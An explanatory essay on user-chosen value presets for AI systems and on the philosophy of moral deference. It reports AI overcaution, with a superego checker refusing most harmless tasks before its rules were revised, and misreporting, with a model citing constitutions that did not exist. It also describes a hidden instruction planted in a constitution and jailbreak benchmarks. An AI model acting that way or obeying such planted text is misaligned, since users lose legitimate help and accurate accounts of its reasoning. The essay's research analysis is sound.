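# Delegating moral judgment to trusted curators of AI value presets

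## What a value preset is and how it changes what an AI does

A value preset is a ready-made set of moral instructions or training that a user adopts to govern how an AI system advises or acts. A vegan might load one so that a shopping assistant never orders leather or gelatine. A religious family might pick one that keeps a homework helper within the teachings of their church. In both cases, the user relies on moral rules that someone else wrote, as most people who keep a religious diet do.

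A curator is a person or body that writes, selects or endorses a value preset for others to use. Curators can include ethicists, dioceses, medical associations and people with large online followings. Endorsement counts because a bishop who recommends a preset, for example, lends it a bishop's standing even without having written any of it.

Many presets take the form of a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer trains or instructs an AI system to follow. The word spread through Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In that method, a model criticises its own draft answers against written principles and revises them, and the revised answers become training material. A preset can instead be a library of documents, or a small trained model with no list of principles.

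A system that accepts presets from anyone also needs baseline rules that apply whatever preset the user has chosen. For example, it should refuse to help with a bombing even if the preset permits it.

### From a body of values to a decision

A curator's good judgment helps the user only if four things are right: the values the curator holds or speaks for, the text or training material in which the curator sets them down, the behaviour of the model that works from that material, and the decision the user makes after reading the model's advice or letting the model act.

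Suppose a man admires an ethicist's books on honesty and has adopted the ethicist's preset. His mother is seriously ill, and he asks his assistant whether to tell her how bad her scan was.

The values may be wrong. Perhaps the ethicist's strict view of honesty suits business partners but is mistaken about frightened patients. Then the conversation will go badly even if the text describes that view accurately, the model follows it and the son pays attention.

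A preset can also misstate its author's values, even when those values are sound. For example, an ethicist might believe that nobody should lie to a patient but that a patient may decline to hear a fact, yet write "never withhold a relevant fact" because the exception seemed too obvious to mention.

Even if the preset includes the exception, the model may apply it when the son writes "my mother" but not when he writes "the patient". Or the model may get everything right and advise him to ask her how much she wants to know, but the son, who has been dreading the talk, takes this as permission to say nothing.

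These failures look much alike to someone who sees only the advice. They can also cancel out. If the text omits the exception and the model happens to ignore the text, the advice comes out right, and the son gains confidence in a preset that isn't working. A run of good results is therefore fairly weak evidence that every part works, and a bad result doesn't show which part to fix. The parts also need different checks, because whether the ethicist is right about honesty is a moral question, while an engineer can test whether the model follows the text without having any view about honesty.

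In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested how much wording alone changes what a model does by giving nine frontier models three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a growing chemical leak but has been instructed to wait until lawyers have reviewed the matter. They wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact, raised the stakes in five steps, and sampled each combination 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, rewording changed how often a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs.

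The figure of 99 is a maximum, and the scenarios were dilemmas with two defensible answers and no curator's preset to settle them, so it doesn't estimate how presets perform. Still, a curator who tests a preset on one phrasing of a question should not assume much about how it will handle another.

### What a preset replaces

A user who loads no preset gets the developer's default, which is also a choice of values. Anthropic added what it called character training to Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* reproduces an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic described constructing traits that the model should have. Anthropic has since written a constitution for its models, which *Claude's Constitution*, a third-party guide, describes as a training specification. The constitution sets out which values Claude should hold, which behaviours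 are hard constraints, and which are matters of judgment.

Some values enter a model with less deliberation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to the filters that sort good training text from bad, which reflect their designers' ideas of quality. Commercial interests also affect the default values. A commentary in Lawfare observed that Anthropic's preference for moral reasoning over a rulebook could shield the company from liability, intentionally or not, and that the need for revenue might push it the other way.

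*VALUEFLOW* (2026) scored how strongly models expressed particular values, on a scale from −10 to 10, before and after steering. Every model had its own default scores before steering. A user who doesn't choose a curator's values therefore gets the developer's values rather than a neutral model.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, uses consent to distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Guidance is consented when users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher aims, and it is imposed when someone else defines or enforces those aims. By this test, a preset that the user picked is better than a default that nobody picked, but only somewhat. Someone who loads a preset without reading it has agreed to trust the curator but has hardly consented to the content.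 Presets also can't cover everything, and the model falls back on its training for whatever they leave out.

Presets depend on an ability that researchers call steerable pluralism. A model has it if it responds faithfully when given a perspective, group, role or value to represent. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) defines the task as choosing, from a set of candidate responses to a situation, the one that best reflects a target perspective, rather than sticking to one fixed outlook as an ordinary model would.

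Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish steerability from two other aims also called pluralism. Their example is whether a city should expand car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the model lays out the range of positions that people support. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a survey would. A steerable model follows an instruction, such as to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and argues coherently from that priority.

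Changing the answer is the easy part. Wu and Bodhwani propose a check for cases where the perspective belongs to a group whose opinions somebody has surveyed:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P_H is the spread of answers among the real people, P₀ is the model's spread by default, P_s is its spread under steering, and D is any measure of the distance between two spreads. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the people. Suppose 80 percent of a community would turn down a certain job on principle. The model turns it down 50 percent of the time by default, and 100 percent of the time when prompted to answer as a member. Steering moves the model's behaviour by 50 points but only reduces its distance from the community from 30 points to 20, because the steered model exaggerates how uniformly members would refuse.

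An ethicist's preset isn't based on a survey of a population. For a role or a value, Wu and Bodhwani ask for whatever evidence suits the condition, which here would presumably be the ethicist's own verdicts on cases that the preset's text does not mention. Fidelity is the general term for how closely an AI system's behaviour follows the values its preset claims to express.

### How a preset reaches the model

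The simplest way to apply a preset is through the prompt. Software places the curator's text ahead of the user's question, and the model works from both, with its parameters unchanged. The curator controls every word and can correct a mistake the same day. The user can read the full text if the curator publishes it. Neither can see how much weight the model gives it. In the tests of *VALUEFLOW*, instructions to value or reject something strongly shifted Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4, but had much less effect on Phi-4 and Claude-4, especially when the instruction was to reject a value. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the same text probably still amounts to a different preset on a different model.

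With retrieval, the curator assembles a library of approved documents instead of writing a code of conduct. When a user asks a question, software searches the library for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Magisterium AI, which answers questions using Catholic Church documents, works roughly this way. The curator controls which documents are in the library but not which passages are retrieved for a given question. One advantage is that users can open the cited passages and check whether they support the answer, though they won't see contrary passages that the search missed.

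Fine-tuning goes deeper because the developer changes the model's parameters, training it further on examples of the behaviour the curator wants. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with four constitutions drawn from ethical systems. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and used the Constitutional AI method to produce the examples. They were prompted by the finding that fine-tuning on narrow tasks can make a model misbehave broadly, and they studied the converse, which they call "emergent alignment". Either kind of spread leaves the curator with only partial control, because the curator chooses the constitution and perhaps the examples but not how broadly the training changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning also gives users the least to inspect. They can read the published constitution and, with luck, the training examples, but nobody can read the parameters as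 a moral code, so users have to question the model and see what it does.

A compromise is to train small models and attach them to a large one. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced a pool of "community" models, each a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on one community's writing. The first six covered left, centre and right-leaning news and social media. In steerable mode, each small model comments on the user's question, and the large general model selects the comment that best reflects the perspective the user named and bases its answer on it. This produced modest gains in two tests. In the first, the system judged whether a given value supports a given situation, opposes it or could go either way. With ChatGPT as the large model, it was right 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.9 percent for the best rival method, which was a prompt. In the second, it predicted the most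 common answer to survey questions in a demographic group and was right 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for ChatGPT alone.

The curator of a community model controls its training texts and the finished model, but not which comment the large model chooses when producing its answer. The user can read the comments and compare them with that answer.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, wrote to 236 researchers, collected 61 models from them, and combined up to 32 at a time using 14 different methods. Contributors can add or withdraw their models, which seems a useful kind of control for a curator. However, the three highest-ranked methods all retrain the models after they are contributed, so a model that was faithful when the curator handed it over may not stay faithful. The curator would have to test it again to find out.

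The remaining route leaves the general model unchanged and adds a second program that checks the model's planned steps before they are carried out. This program applies rules the curator writes and can stop a step that breaks them. The user can read the rules and, if the system keeps a log, can also read why the program stopped a particular step.

### The superego system

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a checker, called a superego after Freud's term for the internal moral overseer. The superego supervises an "inner agent", an AI system that plans and carries out tasks. It steps in before an action takes effect, for instance after one program has found an item to buy and before another pays for it.

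The user starts by selecting one or more "Creed Constitutions". The paper's examples include vegan living, Jewish dietary law, Hindu principles and suitability for schoolchildren. For each, the user sets a dial from 1 to 5. At 1 the constitution is a gentle suggestion, at 3 or 4 a strong recommendation, and at 5 an absolute mandate. When the inner agent proposes an action, the published procedure runs like this:

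1. Compare the action with the universal floor. If it breaks any rule there, block it.
2. Otherwise compare it with every rule of every selected constitution, at the level on the dial, and list the violations.
3. If the list is empty, allow the action.
4. If the list contains a critical violation, such as one against a level 5 constitution, block the action.
5. If the violations are ambiguous or the guidance conflicts, stop and ask the user.
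6. In all other cases, write an alternative that complies and send that forward.

The order of the steps is as predictable as in ordinary software, but a language model judges whether an action violates a rule. Behaviour can therefore still differ from the text, though the gap now arises in the checker, where at least somebody is watching for it, rather than in the inner agent.

The vegan constitution shows the kind of decisions curators make. If the user has not declared a level, the system should assume level 3 or ask. The constitution also allows personal exceptions, such as eating bivalves or wearing secondhand leather. These are moral positions, and many vegans would dispute the exception for leather. A user who never sets a level gets the curator's guess at how strict a vegan should be. Anyone can at least read the constitution, which is a file supplied to the model through the Model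 Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data.

Watson and colleagues also built a prototype marketplace where users and communities can publish constitutions, search for other people's, and "fork" them, meaning copy and adapt them. Curators might one day be able to charge for highly curated constitutions. As safeguards, constitutions that directly violate the floor are invalid, and users can rate and flag what they find. Forking is useful but complicates trust, since people may still associate a copy with the original curator's authority even if two of its clauses have changed.

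In one test, the team hid an instruction in a constitution that told the superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the inner agent write a poem about trees instead. The superego complied at first, but after several repeat attempts within a short time it began to refuse, apparently because the pattern looked like manipulation. When the team edited the floor to permit such overrides, it complied again. Whoever writes a constitution can therefore instruct the system to do things the user never wanted, and whoever writes the floor can override both the constitution's writer and the user.

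The project's lead author now promotes the Value Context Protocol (VCP). *The VCP Credo* (Watson, 2026) presents it as an open specification that no company owns and that is still under interim governance. VCP's *Core concepts* describes constitutions with version numbers and adherence levels. It also describes "hooks", which are checks that the surrounding application runs at fixed points so that the model cannot skip them. The planned scheme ranks hard constitutional rules above situational and personal ones, but no software kit implements it yet.

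A distribution service called Creed Commons exists. A November 2026 release of Creed Space's *vcp-sdk* lets users install constitutions that carry a cryptographic signature. According to its documentation, a signature proves "integrity and origin, not semantics". It shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the file is any good or says what its title suggests. A separate "verified" tier adds a second signature after automated checks, adversarial testing and human review.

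### What the benchmarks measured

Watson and colleagues tested the superego on two public benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model produces harmful output under attack, and the team used its human-written "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. AgentHarm records which harmful and harmless tasks a tool-using agent refuses. All figures are percentages.

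| Test and inner model | Without superego | With superego |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 12 | about 2 |
| HarmBench, harmful responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| HarmBench, harmful responses, GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 99.4 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused, Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0 | 100; after revision 96.6 |
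| AgentHarm, harmless tasks refused, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5 | about 75; after revision about 50 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks refused, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3 | 52.3; after revision 2.27 |

On AgentHarm's separate harm score, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.277 to 0.00473, the paper's headline 98.3 percent reduction. The attacks were old, and GPT-4o resisted nearly all of them unaided, so its results provide little evidence.

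At first the superego refused about half to three quarters of the harmless tasks. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 such refusals with Claude and judged 11 of them right, because the supposedly harmless request looked like fraud or a copyright violation, and only 5 plainly wrong. They then revised the floor's wording, for example by telling the superego to assume that users may use accounts they have access to. With Claude, refusals of harmless tasks fell to the level of the bare model. Refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 100 to 96.6 percent, so the perfect score and the low rate of false alarms came from different versions of the text. Still, the improvement took only two rounds of plain-English editing and no retraining, which is a point in favor of this approach. It also shows that a sentence or two written by a curator can greatly change what an AI refuses.

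The benchmark runs used the universal floor as the superego's constitution, with no vegan, Jewish or Hindu text, so they don't measure how faithfully a superego follows a particular creed. A superego that completely ignored the vegan constitution would have earned the same scores. The scores measure harm avoidance against a standard that is supposed to be the same for everyone, but presets exist to handle matters on which people differ.

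The paper's closest thing to a test of creeds is an anecdote in which the team loaded 28 constitutions at once to plan a picnic. The inner agent drew on only a few of them and justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" constitution and a "Trauma-Aware" one, neither of which existed. A user who read that explanation to check the system's reasoning would have been falsely reassured.

### Two creeds and one weekend

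Watson and colleagues mention that a future system would need to solve the problem of merging a vegan constitution with a religious one that forbids travel and work on a holy day. They report no trial of such a merger, but the procedure is simple enough to carry out by hand on an invented case.

A woman is organising a family gathering that lasts from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon. She loads a Sabbath-observance constitution at level 5 and a vegan constitution. She forgets to set a level for the vegan one, so its default of 3 applies. The Jewish Sabbath runs from sunset on Friday to nightfall on Saturday.

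Her agent proposes a cheese board for Sunday brunch. The floor and the Sabbath text both allow cheese, but the vegan rules, set at level 3, forbid it. The violation is neither critical nor ambiguous, so the superego substitutes something like hummus and the plan goes ahead. Next the agent proposes a coach trip to a lake on Saturday afternoon. This breaks a level 5 Sabbath rule, so the superego blocks it.

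Saturday lunch is harder. The only vegan caterer in town cooks and delivers on Saturday, which the Sabbath text forbids. A delicatessen will deliver on Friday afternoon, but all its dishes contain egg. With the dials at 5 and 3, the superego blocks the caterer and tries to change the delicatessen's menu, which is tolerable if the delicatessen can leave out the egg.

Now she notices the vegan dial and turns it up to 5. The caterer and the delicatessen each break a critical rule. According to the paper's description, the system may pause and ask the user when constitutions make conflicting demands. In the published procedure, though, the test for critical violations comes before the test for conflict, so the superego blocks both lunches without asking her which commitment should give way. Swapping two lines of code would fix this and return the moral decision to her.

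The team sketches another solution, which is still theoretical. Each constitution would have a weight for its importance and a threshold that separates minor violations from major ones, and the AI would look for the plan with the lowest total of weight times severity. If the Sabbath text has a weight of 0.9 and a paid Saturday delivery has a severity of 0.8, the delivery scores 0.72. If the vegan text has a weight of 0.6 and a little egg has a severity of 0.3, the egg scores 0.18, so the family eats egg. The result depends on who enters the numbers. Under the proposal, the constitutions define their own weights, and a curator who believes in a cause has little reason to enter a low one.

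A constitution that says only "observe the Sabbath" doesn't specify whether the agent should arrange cars, since Orthodox practice forbids driving on the Sabbath but many Conservative Jews drive to synagogue. It also leaves open whether a user has done business on the Sabbath if her agent pays a deposit on Saturday morning, on instructions she gave on Thursday. An engineer has no standing to decide these questions, and unless someone with authority in the tradition settles them in the text, the model will answer them from its training.

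## When it is reasonable to take moral views on trust

Adopting a preset means taking somebody's word about right and wrong, at least some of the time. People take one another's word about most things. If a man believes that bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas because a chemist told him so, nobody thinks less of him for it. But if the only reason he can give for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a thoughtful colleague told him so, most people find this odd, including people who agree with him.

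Moral deference means accepting a moral view because someone trusted holds it, not because one sees the reasons for it. A man might defer in this way to a colleague who thinks eating meat is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes the puzzle in terms of what he stands to gain. If the colleague knows that eating meat is wrong, the man can apparently acquire that knowledge just by believing the colleague, and it is hard to see why anyone should object. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* uses the usual labels, "pessimists" for those who think trusting moral testimony differs in some important way from trusting other testimony, and "optimists" for those who deny it.

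Much of what looks like moral deference is less troubling than this. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, sorts the cases by what a person takes on trust. Someone who gives up lobster because a biologist says that lobsters feel pain takes a fact on trust but supplies the moral principle herself. Howell calls this empirical deference and sees little wrong with it. In derivative deference, the adviser works out what a person's own values imply. For example, a woman who believes both in honesty and in honouring her parents asks a priest whether to lie if her parents ask whether they were good parents. In foundational deference, which Howell finds the most troubling, she asks the priest what to value. A vegan preset can involve all three kinds. It can supply facts about which glues contain animal products, a ruling on whether veganism rules out oysters, and,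 for a newcomer, the concern for animals itself.

### Whether anyone can learn morality by being told

There are two different objections to the man's reliance on his colleague. One is that he doesn't know that eating meat is wrong, because testimony can't pass on moral knowledge. The other is that, even if he does know it, he shouldn't base a moral view on that kind of knowledge. The philosopher Robert Hopkins drew this distinction and thought that pessimists do better to grant the knowledge. As Hills reports his proposal, a person needs a "right" to a moral belief, and to have that right they must be aware of the reasons why the belief is true.

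Hopkins seems correct that there is a stronger complaint against moral knowledge by testimony than the usual one, the credentials problem. This is the difficulty of identifying a reliable moral adviser without already knowing the right moral answers. The difficulty is real, but it can't fully explain the unease about moral testimony, which remains even when the adviser is known to be reliable. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that everyone knows to be reliable, and it still seems a bad idea to get one's moral beliefs from it. He also imagines a man with amnesia who learns what he used to believe. The man should go back to thinking his wife's name is Lanie if he learns that he used to think so, but it seems strange for him to readopt the view that abortion is wrong just because he learns he once held it, even though he has no special reason to suspect his former self of incompetence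 or manipulation.

Hills adds that doubts about whether anyone is reliable on moral questions apply equally to one's own judgment, so they might justify having no opinion about eating meat but can't explain the feeling that one ought to think it through oneself. *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (2019) argues that all the major theories of how testimony justifies belief support treating moral testimony like any other kind.

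Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, argued that moral realists need to explain this oddness. Realists hold that there are moral facts, much as there are facts about geography. If so, some people should be better than others at discovering the less obvious ones, and deferring to those people should feel no stranger than asking a geographer about rivers.

The crude view that moral claims merely vent feelings easily explains why taking moral views on trust seems odd, but, as Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony*, it can't explain moral disagreement. More careful anti-realist views allow for moral truth and knowledge, so they still have to explain the oddness. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a modest explanation that needs no metaphysics, tracing the oddness to a general suspicion of deferring to one's peers, people no better placed to judge than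 oneself. If that is right, the oddness should fade when the adviser is clearly better placed, as a curator with a following is supposed to be.

### The case against deference

Hills's own explanation starts from moral understanding, which is grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to judge similar cases for oneself. She breaks it down into six abilities. For example, suppose the verdict is that buying a new leather jacket is wrong, and the reason is that the money pays for killing animals. Someone who understands the verdict can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in his own words. He can infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and he can do both in similar cases. If he considers a secondhand jacket, he notices that no money reaches the slaughterhouse, so the original reason may not apply, whereas someone who knows only the rule "no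 leather" has to ask again.

Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and one because cheating is bad for business. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change because somebody told him it was right. His motives are decent, but he isn't responding to what makes the act right, so on her view it lacks moral worth. She still allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and do as they're told, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine does better not to start, even though a temperate person would have one.

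Testimony can include reasons, as Sliwa notes. If a friend says "don't do that, it's cruel", the listener learns both that the act is wrong and why. Hills replies that understanding is a bundle of skills, which people acquire by practice. That seems right, but then the account is an objection only to presets that leave out the reasons and to users who never practise, and neither is inevitable.

The other trouble comes from how hard understanding is to get. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that if the point of thinking for oneself is to reach understanding, the case for doing so weakens as the chance of success falls. A person who is likelier to work out the ethics of meat than the ethics of torture would then have more reason to defer about torture, and people with less education would have more reason to defer about nearly everything. Knutzen finds this dubious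 and wants an objection to deference that applies more equally. (It's possible to be less bothered. Someone hopelessly confused about torture perhaps should ask for help.)

Howell thinks it is a mistake to focus on understanding. His character Urkel has studied ethics and reasons impeccably but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals whether needless pain is bad and builds everything else on the answers. Apart from the basic judgments, which few people can explain anyway, he understands as much as anyone. Ursula can explain very little, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it, and Howell sees something admirable in her that Urkel lacks. On Howell's account, a virtue ties belief, feeling and action together, and deference supplies only the belief. A person who hears from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still be bored. Similarly,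 someone who hears from an expert that he should give to the poor may believe it and give, but resent doing so. Howell's criticism is of that person's character rather than of the giving.

In *Symposium II*, Lillehammer and Crisp disagree about whether moral testimony poses a special problem. Lillehammer argues that it doesn't, and that much depends on ordinary facts, such as who deserves trust. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp defends the view that relying on testimony conflicts with practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. He presents this as a pro tanto objection, one that counts against deferring without settling whether to defer.

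Even as a limited objection, the appeal to virtue is weaker than it looks. Hills points out that a person can "just see" that helping the needy is right and still not care very much, so a lack of feeling isn't unique to deference. Trusting someone might even be the first step towards a settled and heartfelt view. Knutzen argues that virtue can't be the final explanation of why we should do something. The honest shopkeeper should give a boy the right change because that is fair to the boy, and the act shows virtue only because it responds to that fairness. Likewise, we have to know when deferring is appropriate before we can say whether a virtuous person would do it.

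Andreas Mogensen proposed that the unease comes from an ideal of authenticity. On this view, people's moral convictions should express who they are, and a conviction held only on another person's word expresses little about the holder except trust. This fits the man with amnesia rather well, since the old view of abortion is no longer his. But Mogensen himself called the value of authenticity uncertain, and with reason, since a bigot who sincerely works out his own bigotry is no better than one who defers to a kinder neighbour.

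Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail, and looks instead to what people owe their community. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, summarise Fileva's view that a society works out its morals jointly, that everyone has a duty to take part, and that people who merely defer free-ride on those who think. Knutzen makes a related point about justification. If Tammy is a vegetarian because Sam told her to be, she can offer other people only facts about Sam, but they want to know why eating meat is wrong.

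These social objections matter more for presets than the objections about character, because a user can't waive them. Someone may decide he doesn't mind being slightly less virtuous. But if he follows an ethicist's preset and keeps his mother's diagnosis from her, his sister can fairly expect a better explanation than that he trusted the ethicist.

### The case for it

Sliwa begins her defence of taking moral views on trust with people whom nobody would criticise for doing so. A couple whose families are both paying for the wedding wonder whether it's fair to ask the richer family for more. A journalist leaving for a war zone wonders whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. Each asks a friend with good judgment and does what the friend advises. They might do this because they have a stake in the answer and don't trust themselves to be impartial, or because the friend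 is better at this kind of question. Sliwa compares learning to spot unfairness to learning to read X-rays, which gets easier the more of them one has seen.

She then explains the odd cases without faulting testimony itself. When a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin a new suit to save a drowning child, it is disturbing that he needed to ask, but since he did, he was right to phone. Other people ask for advice so that they'll have someone to blame. Deferring to a friend about eating meat looks bad because thoughtful people disagree about it, so even a generally sensible friend isn't a reliable guide. The buyer of a disputed Monet has the same problem, since picking one of the disagreeing experts won't tell him whether the painting is genuine.

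Sliwa's argument is a good defence of asking friends for advice, but a weaker defence of relying on curators, whose presets mostly deal with the kind of disputed question on which she thinks testimony fails.

Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative where any member can veto an applicant. The women keep rejecting men whom they consider sexist. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He feels he can't endorse the women's decisions because he can't see what they see, so he moves out. Jones thinks he should have believed them, because they had experience that he lacked and he knew from past cases that he tended to miss sexism.

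In a review of Jones's paper, Wiland (1999) questioned whether Peter would be borrowing a moral judgment at all. Peter might learn from the women only that an applicant treats women differently, and then apply his own principles. Wiland also observed that Peter could believe the women and still prefer a house with majority voting. He suggested that moral trust mainly means taking advice about what to do. That account fits a preset better than one based on belief, since an assistant that acts for its user needs only instructions. Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn that people who trust themselves too much and refuse even limited deference make it harder to deliberate together. Peter's case supports limited deference because he already holds the value, he knows what he's bad at, and the women are good at it.

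### The argument from risk

David Enoch's argument for deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014) is the most ambitious. It starts from the duty not to run needless risks of wronging people. If somebody else is more likely to be right about what one owes to others, insisting on one's own judgment exposes those others to extra risk, so deference can be a duty. (Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski built theories of authority on a similar thought.) *Moral Deference*, which restates the argument, limits the duty to cases where other things are equal. It also explains why deference still feels fishy. Moral emotions are directed at particular things, such as a person's pain, and someone who defers may know that an act is wrong without appreciating what makes it wrong.

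Suppose a user faces 200 moral decisions over several years. On his own he gets 70 percent of them right and makes 60 mistakes. A curator would get 85 percent right and make 30, so following the curator throughout would halve his mistakes. Many of the mistakes he avoids would have hurt somebody, and it would be hard to justify them to the victims on the grounds that they helped him develop morally.

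The user could listen to the curator and then decide for himself, but that helps only if he can tell when to overrule the curator. If every question has a yes-or-no answer and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree about 72 times, with the curator right in 51 of those cases and the user in 21. If the user overrules the curator without special insight into the case, he is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

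These figures are impressive, but they depend on each question having a right answer and on somebody having measured both success rates against it, which raises the credentials problem. They also depend on the user's own rate staying at 70 percent, although it might rise with practice or fall with disuse.

A curator's average accuracy can also hide a weakness. Suppose the curator is right about 95 percent of 160 questions concerning work and money, but only 45 percent of 40 questions concerning sick relatives. That makes 8 errors in the first group and 22 in the second, for the same 30 errors and 85 percent accuracy as before. The user, who is right 70 percent of the time, would make only 12 errors on the questions about relatives. He would do best to follow the curator about work and money and think for himself about his relatives, for a total of 20 errors, but he couldn't learn this from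 the curator's average alone.

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. If the user's 60 mistakes are all minor, while 3 of the curator's 30 are twenty times as serious and the rest are minor, the user's mistakes add up to 60 units of wrongdoing and the curator's to 27 + 60 = 87. A user in that position should keep relying on his own judgment.

Relying on a preset also assumes that the model gives the verdicts the curator would give. Suppose it matches the curator 90 percent of the time, whether or not the curator is right, and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. The advice is then correct in 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78 percent of cases, which means 44 errors instead of 30. If it matches the curator only 80 percent of the time, there are 58 errors, and even a user who correctly chose a much better judge than himself loses nearly all of the benefit.

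### What changes when the trust is given in advance

In the optimists' best examples, a person with a particular question asks someone who is good at that sort of question, and then decides. Sliwa says the person needs reason to think the adviser is reliable on the issue at hand. A preset's user doesn't yet know what the issues will be, so he needs reason to believe the much stronger claim that the curator is reliable across a range of questions neither of them has seen.

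A user loses a safeguard when his assistant acts on a preset without showing him its advice. Sliwa points out that even reliable testimony is only one piece of evidence, so a patient should not take a spoonful of cyanide for a headache even if a trusted doctor recommends it. A friend giving advice may be tired or joking, or may have misheard, and asking "what makes you think so?" usually reveals this. A user who reads a preset's advice can still reject it if it seems clearly wrong, but if the assistant simply acts, he may never find out that there was anything to reject. He may not even form a belief about the moral question. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action, and a user whose assistant leaves gelatine out of every order without telling him defers only in action.

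Knutzen argues that continuing to hold a moral belief on trust is worse than forming it on trust. If someone learns from a friend how far arctic foxes range, and also that hunting them to extinction would be wrong, nobody minds if she still cites the friend about the range twenty years later. But it is disappointing if she still has no other reason to think the hunting would be wrong. Knutzen allows for exceptions, such as people who have better uses for their time than moral reflection, but the convincing cases for deference are mostly one-off cases in which the person can think the question through later. A preset stays on until somebody turns it off, and nothing about it prompts the user to reconsider.

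When many people trust the same source, they also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people face the same 200 questions. If each judges separately and is right 70 percent of the time, then on a typical question about 700 of them are right and can argue with the rest. If they all adopt the preset of a curator who is right 85 percent of the time, and it reproduces the curator's judgments perfectly, everyone is right about 170 questions and wrong about the same 30. The population makes half as many mistakes but loses its means of noticing them, because nobody is left to object. Knutzen makes the general point about cascades of borrowed belief, and argues that it applies more strongly to morality than to science, because lay people can contribute to moral thinking in a way that they can't contribute to particle physics.

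### Being right, keeping a commitment and saving effort

How much of this applies to a given user depends on why he adopted the preset.

Some people defer because they want to act rightly and suspect that an ethicist or a rabbi has better moral judgment than they do. Enoch's argument addresses these people, and so do most of the objections, since this motive leads to foundational deference, where the user takes on values that he didn't hold before. He has to solve the credentials problem, he is likely to be deferring on disputed questions, and he may end up with convictions that he can neither explain nor feel. Howell gives the example of Gary, who has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them, lacks the patience for moral theory, and so looks up every moral question. Gary is conscientious, but Howell still finds him troubling.

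Other people already have a commitment and want help keeping it. The woman who loads a Sabbath constitution before a family weekend has already decided to observe the Sabbath, and she can explain why if her sister asks. The objections from understanding, character and authenticity mostly don't apply to her, because the values are hers and the preset only works out what follows from them. She is also better able to check the preset, because she measures its success against her own commitment instead of the moral truth. She can judge whether a ruling is sound by asking a rabbi she already accepts or by relying on her own sense of the day. She doesn't rely on Enoch's argument, which gives her little support because a preset can keep her faithful to a mistaken commitment.

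A vegan who set out to avoid harming animals may find after two years that she has been using her preset to settle questions about oysters, silk and her grandmother's fur coat, and that she has gradually come to treat its answers as the definition of veganism. By then she is deferring about the values themselves, without ever having decided to.

The remaining motive, saving effort, need not be disreputable. Moral reflection takes time that a nurse on night shifts might better spend on her patients. If a preset is at least as reliable as her own hurried judgment, she wrongs nobody by using it to choose coffee, and she has more attention left for decisions that matter. The charge of free-riding applies most directly here, but it seems minor when the choice is about coffee. It becomes serious when someone uses a preset to avoid facing a hard question about another person. Sliwa describes a woman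 who asks her mother about every difficult moral decision and then blames her when things go wrong. A preset would make it even easier to shift responsibility in this way because, unlike a mother, it cannot object.

### Advisers that inspire instead of command

Landes and colleagues think that artificial moral advisers should be designed to avoid the problem of deference. They compare two ways Rahij can let Sonja know that it's raining. He can tell her, so that she relies on his word, or point at the window, so that she sees for herself. What they call an "authority machine" follows the first model and tells the user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An "inspiration machine" follows the second model and asks the user why they might choose the pizza, or points out a principle they seem to be relying on, and leaves the conclusion to them.

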